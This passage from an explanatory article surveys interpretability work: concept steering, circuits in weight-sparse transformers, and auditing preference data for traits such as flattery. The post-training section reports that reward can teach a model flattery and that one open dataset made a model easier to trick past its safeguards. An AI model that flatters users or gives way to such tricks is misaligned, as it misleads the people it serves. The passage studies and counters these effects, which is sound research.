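After the first stage, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Training had not included artificially strengthened concepts, so the edit failed the validity condition. The developers then added short training phases with two more loss terms, again with weights of 1. One rewarded the model for activating a strengthened concept, and the other for choosing words associated with it. Steering then did about as well overall as the prompt had on the earlier version of the model, though steering expressed the concept more strongly and the prompt gave more fluent text.

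Weakening a concept can have side effects. In the toy example, setting loan delinquency to zero raised the score of "effect" by 0.9, because the concept had been lowering that word's score. In Steerling, simply subtracting "academic and commercial publishing" promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints". The developers now lower only the scores of words that the concept raises.

These controls are easier to interpret than the lender's λ because the user can name the concept they are changing, see the result without retraining, and undo it. But the annotators in the rating study judged only names, so there is still no evidence about how well people can predict the effect of a given steering strength.

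### Limiting a network's connections

Steerling makes the last step of its computation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make a language model's whole computation readable by limiting how many connections it may have. (The "weights" in the title are the strengths of connections inside the network, not loss weights.) They trained small models on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the strongest connections in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one connection in a thousand remained. The developer sets the number of remaining connections before training, much like the number of active features in a TopK autoencoder.

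The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activity and required a loss of 0.15, which means giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed a circuit and kept the rest of the network, so the model depended on that circuit.

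One circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In it, one neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that record to the end of the text.

The researchers tested their understanding of a circuit for closing lists by using it to predict an error, which is a more demanding test than giving its parts plausible names. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside another list. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, the same as one in five, so a long nested list can look like a short flat one. The researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

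Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the strongest ones. When total size was fixed, a stricter limit on nonzero connections made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero connections improved both.

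The limit also doesn't label the parts of the network. Researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of one researcher's work to understand. The parts of the list-closing circuit still had hundreds of other connections to the rest of the network. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), is more encouraging. It finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining connections can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But a developer who sets the limit still can't know in advance which explanations researchers will find.

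### Reading what ordinary models are about to learn

The strongest language models are not built in either of these ways, so understanding them requires post-hoc methods. Gao and colleagues have begun to connect the two approaches by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate between the two models' internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. These results are preliminary, and the translation needs several extra loss terms.

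Other researchers apply interpretability tools to training data, before a model has learned from it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, study the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour, often with pairs of answers in which people or other models preferred one to the other. Training maximizes a reward, r, minus β times the divergence from the starting model. The best solution has a simple form:

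new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

The weight β sets how strongly the reward changes the model, but no value of β encourages one rewarded trait without encouraging the others. Suppose helpfulness adds 1 to an answer's reward, and flattery adds 0.5 because the people who compared the answers liked it. At β = 0.5, helpfulness multiplies an answer's relative probability by 7.4 and flattery multiplies it by 2.7. At β = 0.25, the factors are 55 and 7.4.

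Bhalla and colleagues use sparse autoencoder features to find concepts that are significantly more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They show these to the developer, who decides which ones the model should learn. To stop it learning flattery, the developer can:

- remove examples in which flattery explains the preference;
- ask for flattery in the training prompts, so that the model links it to the request and not to good answers in general;
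- steer the model towards flattery during training, so that it has no need to learn it;
- subtract a flattery score from the reward.

In a controlled test, the researchers rewrote 5% of the training data to teach a model traits such as overconfidence, formality and cheerfulness. All four methods could reduce the traits substantially, although removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits that spread through a whole answer. The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew which traits to look for. They also examined Dolci, a widely used open dataset, and found that training on its preferences made a model easier to trick into ignoring its safeguards.

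The last method on the list uses a loss weight again. The developer replaces r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept. In the example, if s is 1 for a flattering answer, λ = 0.5 cancels the reward for flattery. At λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, flattery multiplies an answer's probability by 0.55, so the model learns to avoid flattery. This λ is easier to discuss than the lender's because it acts on a named concept, and a developer can read a sample of answers to see what changed. The penalty still works only as well as s measures the concept. If s detects only effusive praise, the model will still be rewarded for subtler flattery.
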